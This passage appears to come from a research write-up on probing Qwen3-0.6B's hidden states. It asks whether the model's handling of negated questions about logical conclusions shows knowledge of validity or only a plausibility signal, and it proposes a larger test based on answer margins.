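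Qwen3-0.6B also differs from the student when the question is negated. A student who knew that a conclusion didn't follow would say yes when asked whether it failed to follow. Qwen3-0.6B rarely answered NO to this question, and when it did, the conclusion tended not to follow. Its hidden states may contain something cruder than a judgment about logic, such as a signal that a sentence fits poorly with what came before or is implausible in itself. The probe's success without the premises suggests that plausibility accounts for much of the signal, but not all of it.

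Forty answers are too few to settle the matter. A better test would measure the margin for YES on many negated questions. If the margin were higher for false conclusions than for true ones, the model would be combining information about validity with the meaning of the question, and the case for knowledge would be much stronger. If the margin were lower for false conclusions, no new cutoff could correct the answers, and it would be safer to say only that the model contains information about validity.
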